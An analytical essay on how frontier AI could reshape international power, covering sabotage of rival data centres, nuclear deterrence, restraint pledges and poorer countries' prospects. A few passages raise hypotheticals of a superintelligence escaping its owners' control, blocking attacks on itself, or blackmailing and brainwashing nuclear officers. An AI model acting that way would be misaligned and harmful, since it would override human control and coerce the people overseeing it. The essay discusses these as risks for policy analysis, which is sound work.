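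Several of Sytsma's assumptions probably make extreme gaps too common. He assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, that the two rivals do not trade goods, and that no third country can help the weaker one. In his model, the strength of each feedback stays fixed for twenty years, and followers do not copy harder as they fall further behind. He notes that if they did, the gap would in many cases stop growing at some very large size instead of widening without limit. He also assumes that owners keep control of their AI. In a version where AI replaces people only imperfectly, he found that a lead could still reinforce itself, though probably at a different pace.

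### How strong the feedback is now

Sytsma's hardware route ties *μ* to the share of its output that a country puts into AI hardware, from 0.3 to 10 per cent a year. For comparison, in late 2025 the world was spending about 410 billion dollars a year on cloud infrastructure, or 0.4 per cent of its output. Even with the strongest learning from use that Sytsma allows, the gap would grow only if the leader invested more than about 2.6 per cent of its output. With half as much learning, the threshold would be 4.6 per cent. Both thresholds assume that technological leads shrink by 15 per cent a year, Sytsma's central estimate from studies of research spending, and that hardware leads shrink by 20 per cent.

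The world as a whole was far below either figure, but the spending is concentrated in a few countries. Aschenbrenner has forecast AI investment of a trillion dollars a year by 2027, which would be about 3 per cent of American output if all of it were American. How much AI learns from use is unknown, and Sytsma had no evidence on it.

The hardware route does not require a lasting lead in models. According to Sytsma's summary, DeepSeek caught up in capability through efficiency, but this did not close the gap in data centres. By the same reasoning, China has the advantage if it builds power stations, factories and robots faster than the United States.

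Sytsma's highest value for self-improving AI comes from a rough calculation. Better methods have doubled what developers get out of the same chips about every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. Researchers he cites think that automating AI research could make this progress three to six times faster, and he uses four. He assumes that half of this software progress matters for the quality of the technology in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up after others have copied the rest. The result is about 0.5. If automation only doubled the speed, the result would be 0.17, about as much as technological leads ordinarily lose each year. With a fourfold speed-up, it would be only about 0.1 if the leader kept a twentieth instead of a quarter.

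The time spent waiting for experiments may limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run, an AI that writes code instantly would only double their speed. Better AI might choose experiments more wisely and need fewer of them, but the supply of chips to run them would still set a limit, and companies also use those chips to serve customers.

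So far there is little sign that leads in AI reinforce themselves. The developer with the best AI model has kept changing, which would be surprising if being ahead helped a developer much in staying ahead. The American lead over China is weaker evidence against self-reinforcing leads, because the gap in ability can grow even if the lag stays the same in months, as the distance does between Kokotajlo's two cars. None of this evidence comes from a period in which AI did most of the research.

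Most economists also doubt that AGI would speed up growth much, as Forethought acknowledges. Economic models usually treat technology as something that makes workers more productive, so tasks that still need people limit total output. If AI and robots did 80 per cent of the work instantly, and the remaining 20 per cent took people as long as before, output could rise fivefold, but no further until machines took over more of the remaining tasks.

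Davidson and Sytsma avoid this limit by assuming that machines can do all the work, including building more machines, so progress in robots may be better evidence about runaway growth than progress in chatbots. In 2026 people still build and maintain the factories that make robots and the data centres that run AI.

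## What a trailing power can do: sabotage, deterrence and endurance

The followers in Sytsma's simulations could respond only with controls on hardware and restrictions on the leader's markets. A real government that expected to fall far behind could also damage the leader's data centres, or rely on its nuclear weapons to deter attack while it tried to catch up. A state that expects to end up only somewhat poorer than its rival has little reason to fight, but one that expects permanent subjection may prefer even a very dangerous war.

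### When it pays to strike

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two ways AI might improve as developers put more resources into it. If it improves gradually, the trailing side would lose more by attacking than by waiting, because it could live with being behind. If AI improves in abrupt jumps that quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting might be worse for the trailing side than any war its attack would start. The leader wants to stay ahead in both cases, because AI is useful at home even without a rival. A third possibility is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas and ordinary elsewhere. American models in 2026 look a little like this, since their lead over Chinese ones is much wider in hacking than in everyday office work.

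Suppose a trailing power is deciding whether to attack, and would lose 100 units if it were subjugated and 5 if it merely became poorer. An attack harms the attacker whether or not it works, because it invites retaliation and risks a wider war. If the attack succeeds, the attacker escapes both losses, and if it fails, its prospects stay as they were. Attacking is therefore worthwhile when the chance of success multiplied by the expected loss from waiting is greater than the harm from the attack itself. The figures in the table are only an illustration.

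| Attack | Cost | Chance of success | Pays if the chance of subjection is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles against exposed data centres | 40 | 50% | above 79% |
| Missiles against dispersed, hardened ones | 40 | 30% | never high enough |
| Deniable sabotage of exposed data centres | 5 | 20% | above 21% |
| Deniable sabotage of well-guarded ones | 5 | 10% | above 47% |

None of these attacks would be worthwhile for a trailing power that faced no chance of subjection. Sabotage becomes worthwhile at a much lower chance of subjection than a missile strike does, even though it seldom works, because the attacker has little to lose by trying it.

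In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller of RAND describes three approaches to preventing such an attack, each of which changes one of these numbers. Protecting the targets lowers the chance of success, threatening retaliation raises the harm the attacker expects to suffer, and reassuring the rival lowers its estimate of the chance that it will be dominated. Retaliation is hard to threaten against an attacker that expects to stay anonymous. It also has to do more damage than the original attack, since a losing state might gladly accept an exchange that ruined both countries' AI industries.

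How a rival responds depends on what its leaders believe, which may be wrong. Mueller points to Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. China's leaders may not feel similarly desperate. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to put it to better use, and would then want to spy on American laboratories rather than wreck them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, agrees that Chinese experts, according to most reports, see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of defeat. The leading power might also be tempted to strike, to keep its monopoly, as some Americans were in the 1940s.

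### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace relies on the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state will not let a rival pursue sole possession of superintelligence unopposed, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project, by covertly spoiling its training runs or physically damaging its data centres. In their view, each government knows this, so none dares to make the attempt.

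States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges in Iran's uranium plant. But in those cases a stronger state attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, the weaker side would have to attack the stronger one, and both have nuclear weapons.

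Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the odds of each, with the United States as the leader. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The most dangerous outcome, in which China makes such an attack and the United States does not back down, has a 17 per cent chance by the same figures.

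Critics of MAIM ask what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is a single, obvious event, but a leader could add computing power in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. The red line usually proposed is AI taking over AI research, but that would also happen gradually. Delaney collects two replies. The first is that a vague threat can still deter. Russian pilots, for example, are more careful because they don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down. The second is that an attacker would probably start with small attacks, which would show the other side where the line was.

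The comparison with Russian pilots is weaker than it looks, because air defences can detect an aircraft, but a government may not be able to tell what a rival's AI can do. Pruet and colleagues think that advances made inside a small data centre could be essentially invisible from outside. Delaney, however, expects China to follow American projects quite well, because American laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and he notes that computing for AI is concentrated in a few large sites. Even with good intelligence, a government can be wrong, as American analysts were about the date of the first Soviet bomb.

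Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He says neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A project that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it. Delaney lists cheaper methods, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage connections to the power grid. He also mentions that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could burn out electronics across the United States, though this would be a nuclear attack on a nuclear power.

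The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation. Mazarr argues that mutual assured destruction was stable because each side could survive a first strike and hit back, so neither gained by going first. MAIM instead depends on each side being ready to strike first, and on evidence that will always be ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting the danger by having states agree in advance on a ladder of responses that begins with cyberattacks, and by building data centres far from cities to reduce deaths in an attack. Both measures would help in a war that stayed limited, but neither reduces the risk that a misjudgement starts one.

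MAIM also works only while data centres are easy to damage. Delaney observes that MAIM's supporters should oppose the strictest computer security, because a rival who can see into a project is less likely to panic, and one who can hack it does not need to bomb it. But few companies would deliberately leave their most valuable property exposed, and the same weaknesses would let thieves copy the models.

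Data centres are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. Cloud services in the region failed, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere. The strikes show that weapons far cheaper than a data centre can put one out of action, but they are poor evidence for MAIM, because a war was already under way and the sites did ordinary business computing rather than training frontier models.

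American policy advice has since moved towards protection. In *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the American Security Project urges the government to designate AI data centres as critical infrastructure and set federal minimum standards for their physical and computer security. It warns that overlapping regulations have concentrated the industry, so that a single failure could affect the whole country.

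### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

A trailing power with nuclear weapons may not need to stop the leader. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in the Perry World House volume that nuclear weapons broke the link between strength and conquest. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet the United States can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to wrestling, where the stronger side can throw the other even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so a country fighting for its survival can outbid a stronger one that is not. To escape this, the leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons before the rival could use them, or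 stop nearly all of them in flight.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make it possible to disable an enemy's missiles before launch and to shoot down those it fires. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, he imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines and the launchers hidden on land, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

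Submarines matter most, because four countries, three of them in NATO, rely on them as a central part of their deterrent. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the sensors would be as good as those otherwise expected around 2130. The newest American submarines are due to retire about fifty years before 2130, and in 2040 the last of them would not yet have gone on its first patrol. Better superconductors are one possible route to such sensors. Superconducting sensors can detect the faint magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, but they need extreme cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for materials that work at higher temperatures, but there has been no confirmed breakthrough so far.

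Fearon answers that finding submarines would not be enough, because the attacker would have to destroy the submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at the same time. If it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 separate targets, it would destroy all of them only 37 per cent of the time. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each one. It could never rehearse the attack against the real enemy, so its leaders would have to trust a simulation. The defender could also add decoys, or move its missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

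The calculation assumes that each target survives or fails separately. An attack on the systems that carry the order to fire might instead stop every missile at once. Fearon proposes cutting these systems off from outside networks much more strictly and protecting radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Disabled communications can also be repaired, so the attacker would have to bomb the country or overthrow its government quickly. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could blackmail or brainwash the officers in charge, although a country facing such an AI would have more serious problems than the security of its missiles. Delaney thinks drones that jam missiles' launch machinery would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

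Missile defence is the easiest of the three to get round. The defender has to track every incoming warhead, while the attacker can add decoys and use missiles that change course at random in flight. Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate government might sneak small nuclear weapons into the United States and hide them there, much as smugglers bring in large quantities of drugs every year.

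Fearon's case against a planned first strike is strong because it depends mostly on things that a smarter AI would not change. Nobody could test the plan or predict a general's coin toss. His case is weaker on timing. Some countermeasures are quick, such as keeping bombers in the air, but new submarines take many years to build. A leader whose technology advanced at ten times the normal speed might find a period in which its rival's old forces were vulnerable and the new ones were not ready. Countermeasures such as bombs hidden in foreign cities and missiles that need no further orders after launch also make accidents more likely. Fearon accepts that such an arms race would be costly and risky.

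Nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion, but not from every loss. A threat to start a nuclear war over lost export markets or a remote border district is hard to believe. Fearon expects that the first countries to use AI well on the battlefield will take some marginal territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. A trailing nuclear power might therefore keep its independence but become much poorer and less influential.

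Delaney gives the strength of nuclear deterrence as the main reason to doubt his first claim, that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If China's leaders were confident that their deterrent would hold, they would have little reason to attack data centres. But deterrence gives little reassurance if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could probably disable an adversary's nuclear forces.

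### Riding it out, or promising restraint

In April 2026, RAND published an alternative to both racing and sabotage, co-written by the same Karl Mueller mentioned above. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to get through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, whoever gets there first. The strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It does not try to win the race or slow it down, and it aims to keep as many options open as possible.

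Mueller's earlier paper in the Perry World House volume describes how a country can make itself resilient. It can shoot down attackers, hide or harden its facilities, or spread them out so that no single loss is crippling. The great merit of these measures is that they require no trust in the rival. But the country must pay for them up front, and half-finished protection may be worth little because an attacker will choose whichever weak point is left. Protection also does nothing to calm a rival that fears subjection. It may even alarm that rival, as American missile defences alarmed Russia, because a leader that is safe from attack has less to fear from using its advantage.

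In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince others that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They argue that no single promise would be enough. An aggressive government would make the same promises and break them once it was dominant, and a government with good intentions might lose an election or change its mind once it had so much power.

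The United States could try to make a promise to China more believable by accepting a loss or the risk of one. A leader who breaks a public pledge risks shame, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries could do little to a state that had outgrown them. Spending money on a gesture of goodwill does not help much, because an aggressive government gains more from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful one does and would spend the money at least as readily. A better idea is escrow, in which the United States hands over something valuable and gets it back only if it keeps its word. This gives even an aggressive government a reason to behave, but only if it values the deposit more than world domination, a condition that would be hard to meet.

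A more ambitious approach would try to make domination technically impossible. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and train the models to refuse requests that violate it. Patell and Guest see this as a useful signal but not a guarantee, because users often get models to do things their developers forbade. The rival would also have to verify that there was no secret model without the rule. An AI that refused to help with conquest might still invent something that made conquest easier.

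Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replying to MAIM's critics, argue that states cannot trust rivals' promises not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest concede most of this for the extreme case, in which a rival is certain that American domination is coming. They think real governments would be much less certain, and that a little reassurance might then be enough to prevent sabotage. Suppose a rival thought it 80 per cent likely that AI could bring domination, 60 per cent likely that the United States would get there, and 50 per cent likely that it would use the power. The chance of subjection would be 24 per cent, just enough to justify deniable sabotage in the table above. If American promises cut the last figure to 40 per cent, the chance would fall to 19 per cent and the sabotage would no longer be justified. The argument is sound, but it depends on rivals believing the promises,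 and they may doubt them when the United States has called its AI plan "Winning the AI Race".

Mazarr would combine the two approaches. He wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and to build resilience in case one of them does. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, which would leave more time for both measures.

RAND has also modelled why two countries might race even if both would prefer not to. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country develops AGI either carefully or fast, and exactly one gets it first. The first receives a benefit *A* and the second a smaller benefit *B*. If either country rushes, both lose *c* because the AGI is more dangerous. Countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first, but a careful country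 facing a fast one has only a chance *x*, which is less than half. A country gains by rushing against a careful rival if (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 16. When *c* is 10, both countries rush and each can expect 50, although each could have expected 60 if both had been careful. When *c* is 20, it is stable for both to be careful, but it is also stable for both to rush, because a country that slows down alone still faces the danger and is less likely to win.

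The model assumes that the countries are equals, agree about the risks and can't sabotage each other, so it fits the United States and China only loosely. In a version with many rounds, cooperation is easier when AGI seems far off and careful work brings larger benefits in the meantime. The formula also suggests that a leader could make cooperation more stable by raising *B*, which it can do by sharing the benefits of AI with the country that comes second. If *B* rises from 20 to 60 in the example, the left side falls from 16 to 8, and it becomes stable for both countries to be careful even when the loss from the danger is only 10. A leader can start keeping a promise to share before the race is over, which it can't do with a promise not to conquer.

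## Countries without frontier AI of their own

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, no nuclear weapons and no means of disabling an American data centre. They could end up worse off without being conquered. They may come to depend on a foreign supplier that can cut them off, and their workers may lose customers to machines abroad.

### Growing richer and falling behind

Income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. British income per head has risen more than tenfold since 1800, so if the ratio between the two grew fivefold, Mali's income per head must still have at least doubled. These figures are rough, because nobody has an estimate for Mali before 1950 and the 1800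 figure relies on data from elsewhere in West Africa.

Historians call the widening of such gaps after industrialisation the Great Divergence. China's share of world output fell steeply between 1820 and 1913, even though its output rose slightly. A country can fall far behind without its people ever noticing a collapse. For the past 25 years the gap has been narrowing because many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones.

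### The White House on a second divergence

In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, considered whether AI might cause another Great Divergence. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), compares countries by their investment in AI, the quality of their models and how much they use them. It generally ranks the United States first, China second and the European Union third. Between 2013 and 2024 private investment in AI was more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the whole EU. According to a Microsoft report the Council cites, only seven countries had a model among the world's best 200 in late 2025, and the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States.

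These figures show who is ahead, but not that the income gap will grow as it did after 1800. The Council lists nine estimates of AI's effect on output. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 1 to 1.6 per cent to American output over ten years, while Goldman Sachs expects it to add 7 per cent worldwide. If Britain gained 7 per cent and Mali nothing, the income ratio between them would rise from 25:1 to about 27:1. Even a 45 per cent gain, the top of the highest ten-year estimate, would raise it only to about 36:1.

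The ninth estimate differs from the others because it assumes machines that can do all human work. It comes from a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which output grows by 45 per cent or more a year. In under five years at that rate, a country's output would grow fivefold relative to that of a country with no growth. Hanson's estimate is the only one on the Council's list that would match the divergence in its paper's title, but the Council sets it aside by leaving AGI outside the paper's scope.

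The Council also has an interest in defending the administration's policy, and this affects some of its comparisons. A chapter called "The Trump Revolution" credits tax cuts, deregulation and cheap energy with strengthening the American lead, and the paper describes the administration's aim as "global dominance through technology exports". The Council reports that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 countries since late 2022, and finds this unsurprising given their forward-looking view of technology. But the partnership began only in December 2025, so it cannot have caused that growth. Most of the paper's data come from outside bodies such as Stanford and Epoch AI, and are more reliable than the lessons the Council draws from them.

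### What a ten-year delay would cost

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note to the Coefficient Giving post, examines the case the Council left out. It treats an economy as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. As AI makes machines cheaper, firms give them more tasks. In the note's central scenario, this shift takes 15 years in the leading economies and raises their annual growth from 2 to 18 per cent.

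His main assumption is that poor countries go through the same change ten years later, a delay he bases on earlier technologies. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. Widespread use takes longer than first access, and smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

He argues that AI would also arrive late in poor countries. Rich economies have more office work, which AI can already do, while poor ones have more farming and mining. Robots are expensive, and poor countries pay higher interest when they borrow to buy them. Robots also need reliable electricity and a factory to work in.

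Once both groups of countries have the full boost to growth, the effect of the delay is simple to calculate. If *B* is the boost and *D* the delay in years, a country that adopts AI late has an income smaller by a factor of

*e*^(*B* × *D*)

With a boost to annual growth of 16 percentage points and a delay of ten years, a late adopter's income after 25 years would be about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay (a factor of *e*^1.6, or 4.95).

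Under the same assumptions, average income in developing countries outside China would still rise from $4,200 to roughly $22,000, but it could have reached about $108,000. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over | Delay | Income lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 years | 4.95 |
| 75% | 10 years | 2.7 |
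| 50% | 10 years | 1.8 |
| 100% | 5 years | 2.2 |
| 100% | 20 years | 24.5 |

Coefficient Giving values each year cut from the delay at $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of annual world output. That figure depends on growth of 18 per cent, which Latham-Proença took from another theoretical model and does not claim to have measured. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan output over ten years, even with high adoption.

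The model includes no force that closes the gap afterwards, and no trade that might narrow it sooner. But its assumption that all countries eventually finish the change is optimistic for poor ones. Mali has not finished adopting electricity, a technology well over a century old. Latham-Proença concedes that his conclusion matters much less if robots fail to learn most physical work, because poor countries could then specialise in it.

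### When cheap labour stops being an advantage

Most countries that caught up in the twentieth century began by attracting foreign companies and buyers with low wages. Their governments could ask for taxes, training or local suppliers in return.

Coefficient Giving offers a simple example of how robots might change this bargain. Suppose a robot does one worker's job for $50,000 a year, including maintenance and power. In Seattle, where that worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000 a year by using the robot. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000, the employer would lose $48,000. If the cost of robots halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to the Malawian wage. The wait would probably be shorter in practice, because workers with poor equipment produce less, so their labor costs more per shirt or shoe than their pay suggests.

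Until then, low wages would delay automation in Malawi but still help the country win export orders. Afterwards, manufacturers would have little reason to go there, and the government would have little to bargain with, except perhaps minerals. The International Energy Agency thinks that by 2030 data centres could need more than 10 per cent of today's supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips. But minerals are unevenly spread between countries, and a mine employs far fewer people than a garment industry.

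Whether poor countries fall behind depends largely on which workers AI replaces first. Alonso and colleagues, whose estimates the Council of Economic Advisers cites, find that AI could raise American output by 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. The high figure is for AI that mostly replaces unskilled workers, and in that case poor countries fall behind. The AI of 2026 is better at programming and office work than at sewing, so the jobs of Ethiopia's garment workers are safer for now than those of India's programmers and call-centre staff.

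### Access that someone else controls

A country that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it because of a decision made abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* reports that in June 2026 the American government abruptly pulled Anthropic's frontier models because of security concerns. Any foreign companies or ministries that had built their work around those models had no say in that decision.

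Some governments get access to the newest systems. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest hacking model, that spring. Britain has skilled testers whose findings are useful to American developers, and few other countries can offer the same. Although India is one of the world's largest users of AI, The Daily Jagran (2026) describes its access to advanced technology and powerful models as a continuing challenge.

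Chinese models may not stay available either. In July, according to Reuters, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models while promoting open AI to the rest of the world.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) define a country's AI sovereignty as the extent to which it independently controls its AI. They compare it with air power. A country can buy excellent foreign fighter jets, but if it cannot design and build its own, it will always rely on a foreign partner. They propose measuring sovereignty partly as the share of a country's AI computing power that it controls itself. A country with 10 units of its own that rents 30 from abroad would score 25 per cent. If it gave up the rented units, it would score 100 per cent with a quarter of the computing power. A government that pursued the score for its own sake could therefore make its country weaker.

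The comparison with aircraft does not fit every kind of AI. An air force can fly for months after its supply of spare parts ends, but a model reached over the internet can stop working the same day its provider cuts off access. A downloaded open-weight model keeps working without its maker, provided the country has computers to run it.

### What national programmes buy

Governments have responded by spending money. The commitments below differ in kind, and some cover several years.

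| Government | Commitment |
|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Mission, 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion), launched in March 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state-backed AI company with a $10 billion venture fund |
| United Arab Emirates | data centres built with OpenAI, Nvidia and other American companies |
| European Union | $40 billion of American AI chips, promised in a trade agreement |
| China | an estimated $56 billion of public spending on AI in 2025 |

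India's budget is too small to keep it at the frontier. According to the Council, training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million, and such costs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a comparable leading model would have cost about $1.2 billion a year later. That is roughly the entire budget of India's programme, which must also pay for data sets, training courses and start-ups. A follower can spend much less, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, so India could plausibly afford a good model for its own languages.

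The Gulf states have the money, but their data centres still depend on American chips and partners. Washington could stop the supply, as it did for China. The Gulf states do gain a place in the supply chain that would be expensive for the Americans to replace, which gives them bargaining power that does not depend on labour.

Europe has the skills to do more in AI but has not acted on the necessary scale. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, put European models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, which overlaps with China's lag. But Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, pays much more for electricity than the United States and employs few of the top researchers. They judge that Europe's main sources of leverage over other powers are limited, although it is home to ASML, which makes chip-making machines.

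Negele and colleagues warn that Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and relative economic and strategic marginalisation. They recommend that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A report is a modest remedy, since the shortages they list are of chips, power and money. Buying $40 billion of American chips would ease the chip shortage but deepen Europe's dependence.

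### China's open models

China has offered countries without their own frontier AI an alternative. In July 2025 it announced a plan for governing AI worldwide and an initiative for cooperation on open-source AI (Xinhua, *Bridging global intelligence divide*, 2025). A year later Xi Jinping made the offer himself at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, urged countries to seize the opportunity of open-source models, and warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". He also promised training and cooperation centres for Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia. The day before he spoke, 29 countries had joined China's new World AI Cooperation Organisation.

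Xi did not say which injustices he meant. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* pointed to colonial railways that carried minerals to the ports, and to patents that put medicines beyond the reach of poor countries. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation focused on Africa, added that digital platforms had earned large sums in developing countries without building comparable industries there. Analysts also linked the phrase to China's memory of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions, which led it to lose control of its tariffs and ports after 1842.

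The offer also serves China's interests. Open models win China users and influence while it cannot yet sell the best models. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* notes that American systems remain the most advanced. If China took the lead, it would have more to lose by giving its models away, and the limits Beijing was considering suggest that its officials know this.

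The independence that countries gain from the offer depends on its form. Once a university in Nairobi has downloaded a model, nobody can take it back, although its maker can stop publishing better ones. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed both an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for developing countries. A cloud platform would spare poor countries the cost of data centres, but whoever ran it could cut them off, as an American provider can.

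At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said he would oppose any "globalist regulation" of it. As long as the United States and China both want customers, countries without frontier AI have some bargaining power, because they can use an offer from one to seek better terms from the other.

### Who uses AI now

The hopeful case rests on countries being able to use frontier AI without building it. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that nearly 60 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore used AI, more than twice the American share. Anthropic's figures, which the Council cites, show that Israel and Singapore use Claude the most per person.

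Poor countries are far behind in using AI. In 2024 middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI and low-income countries for less than 1 per cent, according to World Bank figures in the Council's paper. Middle-income countries have about three quarters of the world's people and low-income countries nearly a tenth, so use per person was about two thirds of the world average in middle-income countries and at most about a ninth of it in low-income countries.

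Price is becoming a smaller part of the problem. The Council reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen at least ninefold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost a little over a dollar in two years. Open-weight models, which trail the closed ones by months, help keep prices down. AI could also supply skills that poor countries lack, for example by advising a Nigerian chemical plant that cannot find enough engineers.

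The Council adds that late adopters may skip steps, as many countries did when they adopted mobile phones without laying landlines. The comparison works for services on a phone, such as advice to a farmer about a crop disease, because the data centre can be anywhere. It works badly for production, because mobile phones spread quickly by letting countries avoid an expensive network of wires, whereas automated factories need more electricity and machinery than ordinary ones.

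The hopeful case is therefore stronger for the AI of 2026, which is mostly software, but the pessimistic case would be stronger if most growth came from robots. Neither applies well to people without electricity, who numbered more than 600 million in sub-Saharan Africa alone in the early 2020s, because a free model is of little use to them until they have power.
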